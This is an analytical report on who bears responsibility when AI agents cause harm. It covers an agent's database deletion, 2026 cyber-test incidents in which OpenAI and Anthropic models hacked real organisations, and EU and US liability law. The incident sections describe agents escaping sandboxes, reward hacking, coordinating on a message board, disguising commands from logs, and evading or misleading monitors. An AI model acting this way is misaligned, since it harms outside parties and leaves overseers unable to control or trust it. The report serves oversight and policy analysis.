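Many people online blamed Crane, and Baba Aissa (2026) took the headline *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") from that reaction. Critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to the Australian Computer Society's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

In his reply, he described what he intended but not what the agent could do. An agent running on a developer's computer can often read the same files as the developer, so a firm should assume it may find and use any key stored there. PocketOS also depended on Railway for its only recent backups. It could have corrected both mistakes without help from Anthropic, Cursor or Railway.

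There is a good general case for making firms responsible for permissions, because a supplier can't tell whether a customer's agent needs to delete storage to do its job. If suppliers had to answer for every excessive permission, they might restrict their products so much that careful customers couldn't do legitimate work.

But the PocketOS case shows why Amazon is wrong to treat an agent as just another developer tool. A deployment script with Crane's token would have run the same commands every time, whereas the agent responded to a login problem by searching unrelated files for another key and deleting a volume. Abdelwahab acknowledges this difference, noting that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. Access that posed little danger with a script can therefore become dangerous when a firm adds an agent, even if nobody changes the permissions.

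By April 2026, companies that sell agents, or invite them onto their platforms, could easily predict that some customers would leave powerful tokens within an agent's reach and that an agent would eventually use one badly. These companies understand the risk better than most of their customers do. The Replit incident had received wide publicity nine months earlier, and according to Crane, Railway's customers had been asking for more limited tokens for years. Railway had promoted its agent connection on April 23, the day before the deletion.

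A supplier isn't responsible for every predictable mistake. If PocketOS chose "Run Everything", it accepted a risk that Cursor's documentation now describes plainly, and no product can protect a customer who removes every safeguard. The case against a supplier is much stronger when ordinary use of its product leads to the mistake, as it did when Railway's standard process gave Crane a token for managing web addresses that covered the whole account.

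The case for holding the supplier responsible is also stronger when the supplier could easily have prevented the harm. Railway already had a 48-hour delay and needed only to apply it to the API. That change now protects customers even if they have never heard of PocketOS or choose the wrong token. Permissions alone would give the same protection only if every customer understood Railway's token types and never made a mistake.

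On the published evidence, Railway therefore deserves more of the blame for the deletion than PocketOS does, although PocketOS made it possible by leaving the token where the agent could find it. Claude made the bad decision, and Anthropic is responsible for training that didn't prevent it, but Railway had no good reason to build a service in which customers couldn't reverse the effects of a single bad decision. Who should pay is a separate question that depends on the law and on any liability caps in the suppliers' contracts. Crane said he had contacted lawyers before Railway recovered the data.

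## The 2026 test-environment breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had switched off the classifiers that protect their products, because the classifiers would have blocked the attacks the testers wanted to measure. The safety of outsiders then depended mainly on the isolation of the test environment and the model's judgement about what to attack.

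### From a sealed test to Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit software flaws to retrieve hidden data. The models worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in this service to get online. The models then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

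According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers between July 11 and 13, obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four of its private code repositories (OpenAI). An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and never meant to release it.

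OpenAI had weeks of warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and by May 26 some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. The agents' activity brought Artifactory down on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

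OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face on July 20. By then, Hugging Face had detected the break-in, stopped it and announced it.

OpenAI could have stopped the tests in June, when its responders already knew that agents were misusing the package service, although it couldn't have fixed flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

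### Why 700 agents joined the attack

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behavior. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Redwood Research, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the message board in July and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

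Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't complete. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, agents worked out how to generate correct flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

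In July, OpenAI said the models were trying to get the test solutions. OpenAI's later *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but adds that many agents kept attacking for days after they had the right flag. OpenAI's scorer never checked how the agents got the flag, so continuing the attack gained them nothing.

This is an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded such behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

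Agents also influenced one another. One recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused, but continued when another agent posted "GO" on the board. Under OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, that message should have carried no authority. A few agents refused to join.

METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They didn't examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

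The two reports also seem to disagree about the agents' attempts to falsify their records. METR and Redwood Research found that agents successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Both statements could be true if they concern different logs, but that isn't clear from either report.

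### OpenAI's missing safeguards

OpenAI's products have several protections that these tests lacked, including Auto-review and instructions to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its task and found that a production harness and system prompt could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's harness in some passages and to Codex's in another, and it doesn't publish the underlying rates.

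Even a hundredfold reduction in bad behavior might not have prevented the break-in. If the number of attackers had fallen by the same factor, about seven of the 700 would have remained, and one agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others then used. Seven agents might have failed without the others' help, but a low rate of bad behavior gives limited protection when a company runs tens of thousands of agents that can share their discoveries.

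OpenAI also ran Auto-review on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI's current monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results come from preliminary experiments done in hindsight. OpenAI had received an alert on June 27 and let the test continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

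### Claude and a test environment left online

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

All three incidents took place in an environment built by Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic run such tests. Claude had to find a flag on a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable, so Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, didn't have to break out of the environment to get online.

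In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag and attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional company's. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes, hoping the fictional company would install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a security firm's database. In the third incident, an internal research model lost its target when the environment shut the target down on schedule. The model searched for the target, broke into a real company's system and eventually stopped when it recognised the company's name.

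The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything.

| Protection | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model's safety training | Reduced refusals of cyber requests | Present |
| Product classifiers | Off | Off |
| Network isolation | Present, but agents broke through it | Intended, but missing |
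| System prompt | Generic, without the product's instructions | Wrongly ruled out internet access and set no limits on targets |
| Monitoring | Security alerts, but no monitor reading the agents' reasoning | Mostly automated review of a sample afterwards |

Anthropic later acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Claude still had its safety training, but because Anthropic had asked it to carry out an attack, it had to recognise when it had left the exercise rather than simply refuse to hack.

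### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that Claude had been told there was no internet access and had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, which was arguably reasonable. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

By August 31, Anthropic was blaming both its operational security and the models. On September 1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after the recent incidents. On September 9, it published a full assessment that identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness,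 a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm (Anthropic).

Anthropic now says it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote in its reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. To test this, researchers showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

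That gap alone doesn't prove bad reasoning. The copies hadn't been told that the internet was simulated, and the researchers asked them directly whether each result looked real. A person who trusted the original instructions might also have explained away a few odd details.

The resampling experiments are stronger evidence. Researchers replayed the record of the incident up to a chosen point, changed what Mythos 5 had just been shown, and let it continue many times. Just before it committed to publishing the package, they added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. A sincere belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain what it did.

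When a line in the results stated outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. It seems to have accepted a possibility of real harm and stopped only when no doubt remained, which fits Anthropic's description of recklessness.

Another experiment tested whether Mythos 5 continued simply because it had already started. Researchers inserted a reminder to interact only with systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had received, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. An instruction can therefore become much less effective within a few turns, and these runs lasted for more than a thousand actions. A clear limit at the start might still have kept Mythos 5 from choosing this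 plan, but the experiment didn't test that.

The other two models had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In resampling, it acted against the company in about 69% of runs. A banner prohibiting access cut this to about 23%, and the model's actions in those runs were mostly limited to reading data. An explicit note from the operator stopped the behavior completely. Evidence that the company was real had no effect. Better instructions might well have prevented the attack by Opus 4.7.

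The research model had been Anthropic's main reason for optimism in July. But when researchers replayed the moment it identified a real company, it backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped by chance in the original incident. When researchers gave it a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so soon after losing its target.

Anthropic had also missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. The model still shouldn't have attacked other people's systems, but in this case the harness itself failed, whereas the main technical fault in the other incidents was in the environment.

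Anthropic used AI models to grade most of these experiments, and it considers its attempts to read the models' internal states inconclusive. It published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis of the most serious case. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, but METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet.

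### The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic chose

Part of the explanation is Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release, a decision only the developer could make. Anthropic trained two versions. The first included early exercises designed to teach the model appropriate boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. The second left these exercises out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

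Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers gave a partly trained Mythos 5 a broader set of exercises. It averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale, where 1 is the least biased reasoning and 10 the most, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the broader set differed from the one Anthropic had removed.

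A customer who chose Mythos 5 because it asked fewer questions couldn't have known about this trade-off. Even Anthropic didn't know how serious it was, because its pre-release tests had never included an impossible exercise with conflicting signs about whether the environment was real.

### Repeating the test with newer models

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. It counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

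The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both older, scored 21% and 22%. Sonnet 5 did best, at 12%. Anthropic warns against ranking the models too precisely, but an unusually bad Mythos 5 explains the results better than steady progress does.

These rates probably overstate the danger, because the AI system that ran the simulation tried to provoke bad behavior. The newer models also caused harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The test does not measure how often they would mistake a real system for a simulation.

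Anthropic found a clearer improvement in ordinary software and data tasks that a model couldn't finish without crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs, which supports OpenAI's view that reward hacking contributed to the real attack.

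In September, Anthropic considered the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases from tests and its staff's own work. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones, but they suggest that the tendency to work around obstacles extends beyond hacking exercises.

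### Which safeguards would have stopped Claude

Anthropic also replayed the three main incidents through safeguards that had been absent from the tests.

| Model in the incident | Cyber classifiers | Actions blocked by auto mode | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would have blocked it | 66% | Missed it, flagging about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked it | 55% | Caught it, flagging about 50% of actions |
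| Internal research model | Would have blocked it | 7% | Caught it, thanks to the model's own reasoning |

The classifiers that protect Fable and Opus 5 would have blocked all three incidents, partly because they would have blocked the whole exercise. They flagged the opening instructions, before Claude had attacked anyone. When Anthropic tested them on Claude's actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of turns, including many from before Claude reached the internet. This is good evidence that a customer would struggle to carry out such an attack with these products, but it doesn't show that the classifiers can tell a real victim from a simulated one. Testers also have to turn the classifiers off, because they would block the test.

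Auto mode would probably have stopped two of the incidents. When auto mode blocked them, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. The research model's actions looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow. Like the model, auto mode's classifier couldn't identify where the exercise ended.

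The offline monitor, which reviews records after the fact, missed the most serious incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. When that reasoning was removed from the records, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations from auto mode's classifier to avoid this problem.

However, hiding the reasoning from a monitor also removes useful evidence. The monitor caught the research model only because that model had recognised the harm and written about it, and OpenAI's agents stated very explicitly in their reasoning how they meant to deceive the scorer. Since neither kind of monitor would be reliable alone, a company could run one with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate if either raises an alarm.

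Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor reliably catches the behavior seen in these incidents, but Anthropic designed it after learning about them.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident between July 25 and 28. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

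Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's finding that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no real-world harm. AISI noticed on July 28 that unusual data was leaving its systems and ended the tests, whereas Anthropic took months to find its own incidents.

This case weakens the explanation that misconfiguration was to blame, because AISI gave the agents internet access on purpose. But AISI had also disabled some of the developers' safeguards and, as Out-Law reports, hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

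Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have realized they were being evaluated, in which case their good behavior might not carry over to real work. In Anthropic's simulations, by contrast, models behaved worse when they thought the scenario wasn't real. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can therefore distort the results in either direction.

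### Anthropic, Irregular and the duty to check

Irregular built the environment, while Anthropic supplied the model and wrote the prompt. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew the connection was open. It hasn't explained what each company thought the other had done, so outsiders can't fairly divide the blame for the connection. Irregular also chose the fictional company name that matched a real website. Anthropic told Claude something false about the internet and set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

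Both companies could have tested the connection before starting or monitored the runs as they happened. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is sensible because Anthropic decides who may test an unreleased model without its usual safeguards, and it can refuse permission until the environment is secure.

It has now asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and verify this before each evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet can turn out to be false. A monitor should follow each run and end it if the model exceeds its limits.

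These practices address most of the known causes, including the impossible tasks that contributed to OpenAI's incident. They also leave much of the work of securing the model to the outside tester, although the developer understands the model's weaknesses better. A tester can check that a network is closed, but it relies on the developer to disclose that a model tends to ignore evidence or keep going after its task has failed. Before July, Anthropic's own tests hadn't shown how serious those faults were in Mythos 5.

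## How the law divides liability between developer and deployer

If the European Commission fines OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, Hugging Face won't receive any of the money. A fine punishes a company for breaching a regulatory duty, such as a duty to assess risks, which it can do without harming anyone. A victim who wants compensation normally has to bring a civil claim and show that the other company is liable. A company can owe compensation even if it followed every regulation.

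The EU's AI Act deals almost entirely with duties, which it assigns separately to the companies that develop models, the companies that sell AI systems and the organisations that use them. Compensation for harm depends mainly on product liability, negligence and contract law, most of which developed long before AI agents existed. The European Commission proposed a directive on civil liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

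### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, calls a company a "provider" if it develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. So Anthropic is the provider of Claude, Cursor is the provider of the coding agent it builds around Claude, and a firm like PocketOS is a deployer. The Act has no separate role for harness providers or special category for agents. The European Commission says it is monitoring agents and will consider ways to address their risks if necessary.

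| Role | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of training content | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The duties above, plus adversarial testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
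| Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, documentation, logging, cybersecurity, a design that lets people oversee the system | December 2, 2027 for most listed uses |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it, keeping logs for at least six months | December 2, 2027 for most listed uses |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure. Companies originally had to comply with the rules for these uses by August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, extended the deadline. The new deadline for Annex III uses is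 December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Coding agents and expense agents normally fall outside the Act's high-risk list, so for most of the agents in the earlier cases, the Act imposes substantial duties on the model developer and very few on the deploying firm. A European firm in PocketOS's position would have had no duty under the Act to restrict its agent's token, even after 2027.

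However, a deploying firm takes on a provider's duties under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer might buy a general office agent to process expense claims and later use it to rank job applicants. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it never changed the code, and takes on the duties in the third row of the table.

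The original supplier then stops being the provider of that system. It still has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A supplier can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms, which may leave the employer responsible for documenting a system it can't inspect.

Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few customers would come close to this by fine-tuning a frontier model. Writing new instructions or building a new harness involves no training, so the developer remains responsible for the model, even though experiments have found that a new harness can greatly change how safely a model behaves.

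Some deployers of high-risk systems will also have to assess the systems' effects on people's fundamental rights before using them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has published a draft template for this assessment and that deployers will have to send the results to a national authority.

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the Act (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By mid-October it had sent requests about the breaches to OpenAI and Anthropic, after deciding that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient. Among other things, it asked whether models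 run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Uuk reports that the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it hasn't found that either broke the law. If it does, it can fine that company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the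 EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can also evaluate a model directly and demand access to it, including to its source code.

The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is "placed on the market or put into service". Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to testing, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements and adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

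Scannell's argument is stronger on this point. The Act defines making a product available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI wasn't supplying anything to Hugging Face when its agents broke in. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but that does little to weaken the argument. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, not accidental escapes, and *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes these trials as involving human participants and prior approval from the authorities.

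But the Commission has better arguments. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its use. That word would have little purpose if everything a developer did before release were exempt. Stanciuc reports that the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

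The exemption also ends when a model goes on the market. Customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex by July 17, four days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, but OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. The exemption could therefore cover the research model but not GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on exactly when GPT-5.6 Sol went on the market.

Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, even if no customer has access to it. That reading would cover an agent that writes code for a developer's own staff in Europe. It applies less clearly to a benchmark run in the United States, which is closer to the testing that Article 2(8) describes.

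### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, deals with compensation. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new rules should soon cover most agents in use, because developers release new models every few months. According to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, a substantial modification made through a software update also counts as a new release.

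Liability under the directive is strict, so the victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Article 4 expressly includes software in the definition of a product. The recitals mention AI systems and apply the definition whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

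The maker of a defective component is also liable if the product's manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. This rule suits agents well because their model and harness can come from different companies. For example, a consumer in Spain might ask a home computer agent to tidy a laptop, and the agent might delete ten years of family photographs. One company supplies the harness and sells the product, and another developed the model.

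The consumer can claim for the destruction of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The harness provider is the manufacturer of the product, so it is liable for a defect in any part of it, including the model. If the model itself was defective, its developer is probably liable too, as the maker of a component. Under Article 12 their liability is "joint and several", so the consumer can collect the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide it between themselves. The consumer doesn't have to find out whether the model or the harness caused the deletion, which outsiders still can't determine in the PocketOS case.

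If both companies are outside the EU, the consumer can claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Neither company can exclude its liability in its terms of service.

The model developer would have a defence if the fault lay in the design of the harness or in the harness provider's instructions. It might argue that the harness included an instruction to keep working without asking questions. Experiments suggest that such instructions can affect a model's behaviour, but it would be hard to prove that one caused a particular deletion. A court can order companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, and must presume that the product was defective if they refuse.

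The hardest question would be whether the agent was defective. Most people know that AI models make mistakes, and the companies would point to their warnings. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer can't avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. A court may also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Deleting a person's photographs when asked to tidy a laptop looks like such a malfunction, unless the request was so ambiguous that a reasonable person might have read it the same way.

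The claim may also be worth very little. According to the recitals, there may be no material loss if the consumer can restore the photographs from a backup at no cost. If the photographs are permanently lost, national law determines how much they were worth and whether the consumer is compensated for distress.

A European PocketOS couldn't claim under the directive for its deleted database, because only natural persons can claim and data used for professional purposes isn't covered. The rental customers who arrived to find their bookings missing couldn't claim either, because a missed car rental is a purely financial loss and the directive covers only injury, damaged property and destroyed data. The firm and its customers would have to rely on contract law or on other national rules, which usually require proof of fault.

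If the consumer in Spain also works as a freelance designer, and the agent deletes client files along with the photographs, the directive covers only the photographs. It excludes data used even partly for work, although it covers physical objects used partly for work. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to prevent too many lawsuits. That concern is understandable, since one faulty update could delete files at thousands of firms, but the rule removes strict liability for the kind of loss that coding agents are most likely to cause.

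Deployers are mostly not liable under the directive because they didn't make the product, but there are two important exceptions. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as its manufacturer, so a firm that builds its own harness could be liable to a consumer whose property the agent destroys. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Under both the directive and the AI Act, a firm's responsibility increases as it takes control of more of the agent.

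### Colorado and California

The United States has no equivalent of the directive. No US jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026). Many US courts also apply the economic loss rule, which bars negligence and product liability claims for purely financial harm, so a firm like PocketOS would often have to rely on its contracts in the US too.

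Colorado has a rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers, but it covers only some discrimination cases. The rule is part of Senate Bill 26-189, which the legislature passed in May 2026 to replace the state's earlier AI Act and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law concerns automated systems that materially influence "consequential decisions" about people. When someone sues over such a decision under the state's anti-discrimination law, section 6-1-1707 assigns developers and deployers their relative shares of fault.

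Suppose an employer's AI screening tool rejects older applicants. If the developer trained it on biased hiring records, most of the fault might be the developer's. If the developer had warned against using the tool to reject people automatically and the employer did so anyway, the employer's share should be much larger. The law requires the court to compare the two companies' conduct, but the court would still have to decide how much weight to give a warning. The rule wouldn't apply to a case like PocketOS, which involved a deleted database rather than discrimination.

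California's AB 316 applies to far more kinds of harm but resolves less about who is liable. Since January 1, 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes this as rejecting autonomy as a complete excuse, and notes that it leaves open how to allocate responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design.

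If California law applied to the PocketOS deletion, AB 316 would bar Anthropic and Cursor from arguing in their defense that Claude had decided by itself to delete the volume. But AB 316 lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was at fault, so both companies could still point to the token that PocketOS left within the agent's reach and to Railway's lack of an undo period. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI", and AB 316 might not stop Railway from making that argument in court, because Railway neither developed nor used the agent.

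AB 316 may also matter for the Hugging Face break-in. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI's agents violated California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The computer crime law generally applies to people who access a computer "knowingly" and without permission. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defence, but the nonprofit may still have to prove that OpenAI, rather than its agents, knew about the access. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

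### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

Neither state law includes a rationale for making one party pay rather than another. The usual economic rationale, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a financial reason to prevent it, and the combined cost of accidents and precautions is as low as possible.

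In an invented example based on PocketOS, a deletion would cost a customer $200,000 and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, so the expected loss is $2,000 a year. The customer could prevent it by managing its tokens carefully, which would take $500 a year in staff time. The cloud provider could prevent it with an undo period that costs $5 per customer. Either precaution is worth its cost, but only one is needed. If the cloud provider has to pay for deletions, it will add the undo period. If customers have to pay, the careful ones will spend $500 and the others, who don't know about the risk, will do nothing.

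This supports the conclusion that Railway deserved more of the blame than PocketOS. The example is easy because either precaution would prevent all of the harm. With agents, each party can usually prevent only part of it.

Suppose instead that better training would cost the model developer $700 per customer and cut the expected loss by $1,000, and that the customer could reduce the loss further by setting careful permissions. If the developer pays for every loss, the customer has little reason to do so. If the two always split losses equally, the developer saves only $500 by spending $700, so it won't improve the training even though the improvement is worth more than it costs. A fixed split can therefore leave both parties doing too little.

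In theory, negligence law gives the developer and the deployer each a reason to do their part whatever the other does, because a party pays if it failed to take a precaution that was worth its cost. But a court has to work out what each precaution would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented. Because the effect of the software around a model depends on the model, the same change to that software could be an obvious precaution for one customer and nearly useless for another.

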